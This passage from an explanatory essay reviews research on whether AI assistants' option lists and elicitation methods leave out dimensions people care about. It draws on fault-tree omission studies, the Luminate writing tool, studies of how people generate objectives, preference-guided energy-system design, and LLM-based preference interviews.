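The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Those who saw the first pruned tree put "all other problems" at 21.5%, but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the experts were almost as insensitive as ordinary people to what was missing. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics' figure for "other" rose 41% of the way to where it should have been, against 16% for students with the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took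 part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. If that applies to lists of options, an assistant that describes colour and finish separately could make a camera's looks seem to matter more than if it described both under a single heading.

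*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tests three explanations for the effect. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may stretch the remaining branches to include them (ambiguity). Or people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The credibility explanation would be the most worrying for an assistant with a good reputation, because people would trust its lists more and have less reason to look beyond them.

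In a related effect called *partition dependence*, people's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided up. For instance, someone estimating the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of next week might start from two cases (Sunday or not) or from seven days. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, retested this with 603 Americans, following the experiments in Fox and Rottenstreich's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003). They found the effect again, though weaker, in scenarios from three of the original studies and called the replication mostly successful. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, records the outcome as mixed.

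All these experiments asked people to estimate probabilities, and none involved AI. Someone who underestimates how often the ignition system is at fault might still remember that she cares about privacy, since she knows her own wishes better than the causes of car trouble. But the students had an "all other problems" branch and a warning that the tree was incomplete, and a list of eight cameras usually comes with neither. The fault-tree experiments make it plausible, but only by analogy, that people overlook an axis on which all the options in an assistant's list are the same.

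### Letting the model name the dimensions

Some software shows people both the options and the dimensions along which they vary. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, built on a now-outdated language model and meant to keep writers from settling on one idea too soon. A writer who asks for a story about a rabbit gets whatever personality, setting and tone the model fills in. If she then asks for versions with different settings, she may never notice that the rabbit is shy in all of them.

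When a writer enters a request in Luminate, a language model lists dimensions that suit the request, with several values for each, such as fantasy or mystery for a story's genre. The program then picks a random value for each dimension, prompts the model for a text with that combination, and repeats this until it has a batch. The texts appear as dots on a canvas, and the writer can rearrange them by any one or two of the dimensions.

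Picking values at random keeps the named dimensions from moving together, so a writer's fantasy stories aren't all cheerful, for example. But a batch is too small to include every combination of values. In the user study, a batch held 40 texts, and a dimension could have up to eight values. Two dimensions with eight values each make 64 pairs, and any given pair has a 53% chance of being missing from the batch. Writers can get missing combinations by asking for more texts with the values they want, but the model's defaults still apply to any dimension that isn't on the list.

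Suh and colleagues tested Luminate with 14 professional writers, who spent up to 25 minutes on a task after a tutorial. All 14 agreed that the dimensions helped them reflect on what mattered for their task. One, who was writing an email, said the dimensions made him think about the level of empathy, which he never did otherwise. Ten of the 14 preferred Luminate to ChatGPT for creative writing, and eight writers who went on using it for about two weeks still liked it for brainstorming.

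The writers used the dimensions less than their praise suggests. They pressed the button for arranging texts by a dimension an average of 1.8 times, and some never pressed it. The study had no control group, so it can't show that they wrote better or considered more kinds of story than they would have with an ordinary chatbot. Several writers also found 40 texts overwhelming, which limits how far designers can lengthen lists to cover more dimensions.

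The model's dimensions varied in quality. It always offered "creativity", from least to most, although writers hardly ever want something less creative. When a participant asked what the world thinks of Peruvian food, the model included gender as a dimension. Although 13 of the 14 writers found the dimensions relevant, only 10 agreed that they were accurate.

Writers could also type in their own dimension, and Luminate would revise every text to give it a value on that dimension. This is the most direct way to correct a list that leaves out something they care about. Suh and colleagues report that five writers used features that generate further texts from dimensions, but not how many added a new dimension. In the example they describe most fully, a writer working on a story about Tom Sawyer as a time traveller added "future" to a dimension called Time Period.

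Luminate fixed one important axis, length. The researchers limited every text to 150 words and left numerical dimensions out of the program because these had seemed unhelpful in early trials. Some writers noticed and wanted longer texts, and some preferred ChatGPT for that reason. So people sometimes notice what every option has in common. But length is easy to see, and these writers all used ChatGPT and knew longer answers were possible. They might not have noticed a tone or point of view that both tools share.

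The study therefore gives some direct evidence that a model can point out dimensions its users would have missed. It doesn't test whether people notice when an important dimension is missing. To test that, researchers could borrow the design of the fault-tree experiments. They would remove a dimension that most writers consider important, keep the box for adding dimensions, and count how many people add the missing dimension.

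### Asking for another axis, or another assistant

The best reply to worries about AI choosing the axes is that people would choose them badly on their own too, and the email writer's experience supports this. Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts struggled to list the relevant dimensions of their own field. The traveller in the earlier example hadn't thought of hospitals until a plan mentioned one. An assistant that has processed thousands of camera reviews may well bring up storage, night vision or battery life before the homeowner does. Even a list that holds one axis fixed gives her more influence than a single recommendation, which fixes them all.

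This is a good reason to let an assistant suggest axes, but not to let it decide the final list. The list can include axes that either party names, so a chooser who adds to the assistant's suggestions loses only a little time. The next step is to start from her own objectives, which requires a way to elicit them.

The homeowner can also turn down all eight cameras, or ask for some that keep recordings at home. Turning them down leaves her with her fallback, so, as the setter model shows, how well this protects her depends on how good the fallback is. Asking for another axis is worth more. If the new list varies in privacy as well as price, her expected gain rises from 0.85 back to 1.42. Because she is choosing alone, the AI can't use further rounds of proposals to lead her back to where she started.

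But she has to think to ask. A general reminder that other cameras exist may not be enough, given how little the warning about incomplete categories helped the students. A specific statement, such as "all eight of these send recordings to the manufacturer", seems more likely to work. An assistant could check its list for features that every option shares and mention the ones people most often care about. This is untested, and it would miss features the assistant doesn't record.

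A homeowner who is trying to keep her recordings private may not want to give the assistant a detailed profile of herself to get a better list of cameras. Even the essay on Schneier on Security, which is optimistic about personalised lists, acknowledges that giving an AI such intimate access raises considerable privacy concerns.

Consulting several assistants is easier for her, because she doesn't have to know which axis is missing. Suppose two assistants each suggest four cameras, with unrelated defaults for privacy. Privacy is constant within each list but differs between them, so her gain from the combined eight is about 1.13, which recovers nearly half of what she lost. Eight assistants with unrelated defaults, each suggesting one camera, would restore the full 1.42. She may also notice privacy for the first time when she sees that the two lists differ on it.

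All of that depends on the assistants having different defaults. If both recommend only cameras that upload recordings, her gain stays at 0.85, and their agreement may lead her to assume that all cameras do this. The evidence on whether a second model adds different values is mixed. Nearly all the models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested leaned the same way in English, so a second one would seldom have supplied the missing values. But the models in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study together covered far more viewpoints than each did alone. A second opinion may therefore help more on some axes than on others, and a chooser can't easily tell beforehand which ones.

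## Can the chooser's own concerns set the axes?

The homeowner would depend less on any assistant's defaults if she told it what she cares about before it looked for cameras. In his 1992 book on *value-focused thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney advised people to state their objectives first and then create options to meet them. People usually start with the options in front of them and ask which is best.

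Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, distinguish two kinds of objective. A *fundamental objective* is something a person wants for its own sake, and a *means objective* helps her achieve something else. Learning more may be a fundamental objective for a student who enjoys it and a means objective for one who wants a higher salary. The distinction matters to whoever produces the options. The traveller may ask for a hotel near a hospital because she wants prompt care if she falls ill. If the assistant finds this out, it can also suggest a remote hotel with a resident nurse, which it wouldn't find by varying the distance to the hospital.

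### What people leave out

Value-focused thinking works only if people can say what their objectives are. Bond and colleagues tested whether business students could do this in three studies. The students first tried to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked any that matched something they had written. Ticked objectives with no match counted as ones they had missed.

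| Average per student | Choosing an MBA (62 students) | Choosing an executive MBA (70) | Choosing a summer internship (28) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Named without help | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The students missed between 53% and 56% of the objectives they later called relevant, even though they had already chosen their MBA programmes and so had recently had good reason to think about what mattered to them. The internship students, who were still deciding, did no better, although they had a week to list their objectives and a reminder halfway through.

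Many of the missed objectives were important. A week after picking their ten main objectives, the executive MBA students ranked them, and 35% of the students had missed the one they ranked first. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had written down.

A list of attractive objectives may lead people to claim more concerns than they would act on, since ticking boxes is easier than remembering. But the internship students gave only 2.9 to the chance to mentor other employees, an objective the researchers had added as a check. Students were also generous when they matched their own words to the list, which would have made them seem to have missed fewer objectives than they did. One matched having multicultural colleagues to meeting senior managers. The studies don't show how often a missed objective would have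 changed someone's decision.

The formula for selection gain gives a rough idea of how much such omissions could reduce the gain. Suppose a student's 13.6 objectives have equal weight and could vary independently, but an assistant varies only the 6.0 she named. The standard deviation of utility is then $\sqrt{6.0/13.6}$, or 66%, of what it could have been, and her gain from eight options falls from 1.42 to 0.95.

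### What helps people remember

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had focused on too few aspects of the decision, and just over a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

The researchers also sorted the objectives from their earlier studies into four categories. In one study, students had named an average of 2.60 objectives in the category where they named most and 0.58 in the category where they named fewest. If categories made no difference, those averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36. Some of this gap would appear by chance, because the researchers ranked each student's categories by the same counts they were comparing. But the gap fits the students' own explanation that they had thought too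 narrowly.

If people get stuck in one category, the names of other categories should help. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic, then added 4.5 more when they saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". A second attempt might have helped even without headings, so in the next experiment 158 MBA students had only one attempt. Those with a blank page listed an average of 9.2 objectives, and those with headings listed 12.7. A third group saw four example objectives first. After an adjustment for those four, they listed 10.45, which wasn't reliably better than a blank page. Three of the examples concerned reputation or rankings, and older research on memory suggests that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

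Directly challenging students to add more objectives also helped, and it helped more when they were also warned that important ones were missing. In the fault-tree experiments, a warning that the categories were incomplete had little effect. The warning may have worked better for the students listing objectives because they had to respond to it by writing something down.

An assistant planning the traveller's week should therefore ask about her health, money, company and getting around, rather than whether she wants "things like a pool or a good breakfast". Headings help only partly, because even with them the doctoral students missed about 9 of the 22 objectives they later ticked. Someone also has to choose the headings, and a traveller who sees none about health may again forget the hospital.

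### Working backwards from a favourite

People who can't list their objectives may still be able to point to an option they like. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024) describes a planning method that needs only this from them. It builds on modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), which looks for very different plans that cost little more than the cheapest.

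1. The computer generates a first set of designs. For a carbon-neutral energy system in Portugal, there were 260, each costing at most 10% more than the cheapest.
2. People explore the designs and choose their favourites, without having to explain why.
3. A program compares each favourite with the average design. If the favourite has over 15% more or less of something, such as offshore wind or battery storage, the program treats this as a feature people want more or less of.
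4. The computer searches again, pushing those features further while still looking for designs that differ from one another.

The new search keeps the same limit on cost and minimises

$$a\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij} \;+\; b\sum_{\text{unwanted}} x_{ij} \;-\; c\sum_{\text{wanted}} x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the capacity of technology $i$ in place $j$. The penalty $w_{ij}$ rises when earlier designs relied on that technology in that place, so the first sum discourages repetition. The other two sums favour designs with less of what people seem to dislike and more of what they seem to like. The coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the balance between these aims.

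Instead of recruiting real people for the test, Lombardi and Pfenninger assumed five wishes: low energy imports, wind farms spread across regions, little new infrastructure, little central planning and little hydrogen. For each wish, they took the 10% of designs that met it best, picked one at random and treated it as somebody's favourite. The computer then ran one search for each favourite and another for all their compatible features together, which produced 270 new designs.

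They scored every design on all five wishes, weighted equally, and counted it as a good compromise if it came within 25% of the best score. The share of good compromises rose from about 1% in the first set to about 18% in the second. This matters most when people see only a short list. With eight designs picked at random, the chance of including at least one good compromise would rise from about 8% to about 80%. Someone who went through all 260 original designs would already have found two or three.

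The new set looked less diverse overall, because the search had concentrated on designs like the favourites. For example, designs with few electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water, became much more common. This concentration would lower a generic measure of variety, but it helps people who really have the five wishes, since they can now choose among many designs that suit them.

Only the wish for little new infrastructure had slightly fewer suitable designs than before. The method can express a wish only as more or less of particular technologies, and pushing one technology to an extreme tends to increase total building. When Lombardi and Pfenninger lowered the threshold from 15% to 10%, so that each favourite yielded more features, the number of low-infrastructure designs nearly recovered, but designs with little central planning became less common.

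The method also partly misrepresented the wish to spread wind farms across regions. Because it compared national totals, it recorded the favourite design as a preference for less onshore wind and more offshore wind. Suitable designs still became more common, but the increase was smaller than for hydrogen. Lombardi and Pfenninger point out that planners could apply the same method region by region, which would also suit people who object to a technology only in a particular place.

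A bigger uncertainty is whether the features the program finds are the reasons for someone's choice. The favourite for low hydrogen also had many solar farms and a larger grid, so the new search looked for more of both. These features may naturally accompany low hydrogen, as Lombardi and Pfenninger suggest. But a program with only one favourite can't distinguish a reason from a coincidence, just as an assistant can't tell whether the traveller chose the harbour hotel for its setting or its ramp. The test couldn't fully expose such mistakes, because the same five wishes determined both the favourites and the scores. Real people may also have wishes that the model doesn't measure.

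### Working forwards from interviews

Bergup and colleagues instead follow Keeney and start with what people say they want. They study the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, a large German campus that must stop emitting greenhouse gases by 2045.

The researchers first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff, energy suppliers and a member of a climate group. A master list helped the interviewees think of objectives they might have forgotten. The researchers then turned the answers into 11 measurable criteria, ranging from running costs to the number of lorry deliveries.

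For each criterion, they then worked out which technologies raise it most and which raise it least. For instance, only a wood-pellet boiler and a plant that burns biological waste need lorry deliveries. They searched by computer for designs that used each of these groups of technologies as much or as little as possible, with five cost limits from 1% to 30% above the cheapest design. This produced 560 designs. A conventional search that varied one technology at a time added 130 for comparison, and the cheapest design brought the total to 691.

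In a second round of interviews, 12 of the 16 people said how much each criterion mattered to them and whether a good result on one could make up for a bad result on another. Two answered jointly, so there were 11 sets of preferences. The researchers used each set to rank all 691 designs.

Starting from people's objectives changed the designs only moderately. It widened the range on four criteria: investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and the space needed on campus. On most of the others, the conventional search had already reached almost the same extremes, though its designs were less spread out. The effect was probably limited because many criteria depend heavily on one or two technologies, so a search that varies each technology in turn will find their extremes anyway.

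The rankings made more difference. The cheapest design, which an ordinary cost model would have recommended, ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on whose preferences the researchers applied. It was in the top 10% for only three of the eleven. No design was in everyone's top 10%, but all the designs in those top groups made full use of a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the data centre. Neither had looked essential before the ranking. The university could therefore agree on those two and concentrate on the main dispute, whether the rest of the heat should come from electricity or biomass.

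People with similar rankings often belonged to different groups, so a planner who consulted one student and one manager could not assume that they represented their groups. The rankings were calculated from what people said in interviews. Nobody picked a design after seeing the whole set, and some people might have chosen differently from what their rankings implied if they had.

The study also found concerns that couldn't be used in the computer search. Several people said that reliability was important, but the energy model didn't represent it. Others suggested using waste heat from a nearby sewage works or building a heat store, but the researchers had no data on either. One of the 11 criteria, the diversity of energy sources, depends on a whole design and not on any single technology, so it could help rank the designs but couldn't guide the search.

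Asking people for their favourite designs can reveal concerns they couldn't put into words, but only if the first set of designs varied in those respects. Interviews let people raise concerns that no existing design addresses, though they have to think of them. A planner could interview people first, generate designs from their answers, and then ask for favourites. Neither study used this combination.

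### Learning the axes from many people

Software can also learn axes from people's judgements of similarity, as in a machine-learning method called quality diversity through human feedback. People look at three items, such as images, and say whether the first is more like the second or the third. The program then learns to place items in a space where distances agree with these answers. If people say that $A$ is more like $B$ than $C$, training reduces

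$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(A,B) - d(A,C)\big),$$

which reaches zero once $C$ is farther from $A$ than $B$ is, by at least a margin $m$. A search can then look for good items in every part of the space, and no designer has to name the axes.

However, the learned space depends on what the raters noticed. Most people comparing photographs of hotels would probably group them by style, while a wheelchair user might group them by entrance. The space also depends on the question raters are asked, because two hotels can look alike but suit different people. To learn a kernel for the traveller, asking her whether she would probably like both hotels or neither would be better than asking whether they look similar.

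Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to find a short list of axes that would suit nearly everyone. They took 18,319 cases from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The people hadn't given reasons, so the researchers had GPT-4o infer the likely ones. They grouped the resulting 4,469 preferences into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the cases. These 21 covered more than 89% of the 4,469.

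The most common categories were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, which GPT-4o gave as reasons in 48%, 39% and 29% of cases. Such categories can work as axes. For instance, when the researchers trained models on the cases where people seemed to prefer concise answers, the models' answers became 60% shorter. But training clearly improved the intended quality in only about 40% of all the categories.

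The list provides little information about people's deeper concerns. The researchers asked GPT-4o for "stylistic" reasons, and many of the questions were technical. Because people's choices between two answers can't show what they think of features common to both, the 21 categories partly describe how chatbot answers differed and would not necessarily include the values on which people disagree most.

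To check the categories, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 other people some of the questions and answers, and several possible reasons for the original choice. These raters selected "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the categories cover over 90% of real preferences. But the raters were guessing at strangers' motives, and could select any listed reason that sounded plausible.

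Even if the coverage figure is right, it measures how often a reason occurs, not how much it matters. The other 209 categories each appeared in fewer than 1% of cases. If one hotel guest in 200 needs a step-free entrance, a list made this way would leave it out, even though it could determine which hotel that guest chooses. Common axes are a reasonable starting point when the assistant knows nothing about the chooser, but they can't replace asking her.

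### When the AI asks the questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it might be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what should count as a valid email address. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up cases for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. The 388 participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated how each person would answer.

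The interviews gave better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed of learning also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread could be due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and said the interviews raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

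The paragraphs about email addresses made the predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may have been chance, but some people had also written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An assistant that treated the rule as final would have removed every ".edu" address before the person saw it. It is safer to use stated objectives to decide what should vary than to filter options, unless the chooser confirms that a limit is firm. The wheelchair user's need for a level entrance is firm, but her £1,200 budget might not be if a perfect hotel cost £1,230.

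An interviewer can also influence the answers. If an assistant asks the homeowner about price, picture quality and night vision, she may conclude that these are the things to think about. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written paragraphs. Similar shares of both groups answered "yes" to each test question, so the researchers saw no sign that the interviews had shifted preferences.

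That is evidence against a large shift in one direction, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the averages. The test also measured only people's answers to set questions, not which concerns they would have raised themselves. The results with example objectives suggest that influence on the concerns people raise is more likely than influence on their answers. Yes-or-no questions predicted well but may carry the most risk, because the model sets the subject of every question. An assistant could reduce the risk by asking an open question first, then going through broad headings, and only then suggesting particular concerns.

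### Leaving room for concerns nobody has named

If an assistant varies the options only in ways the chooser mentioned, she may never notice a concern she forgot. The traveller would have lost nothing if every plan had kept her within ten minutes of a hospital, but if every plan had kept her an hour away, she might never have realised that the distance mattered to her. Repeated rounds can make this worse, because when people's earlier favourites shape the next set of options, each round gives them fewer chances to discover a different interest.

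When features can vary independently, the assistant can avoid much of this problem without giving up much. It can make the eight plans differ in price and access, as the traveller asked, and let their distance from a hospital vary at random. She then gains as much on price and access as before, and if the plans include the distance, she may notice that it matters.

If varying more features would make the plans worse on her stated concerns, the assistant can vary those features in only a few plans. Choosing among six independent plans gives 89% of the gain from choosing among eight, so using two of the eight places for plans that vary in other ways reduces the gain on those concerns by at most 11%. The loss should be smaller in practice, since she may like one of the two for its price or access anyway. The assistant could tell her which two plans are unusual and how, so that she doesn't take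 them for mistakes.
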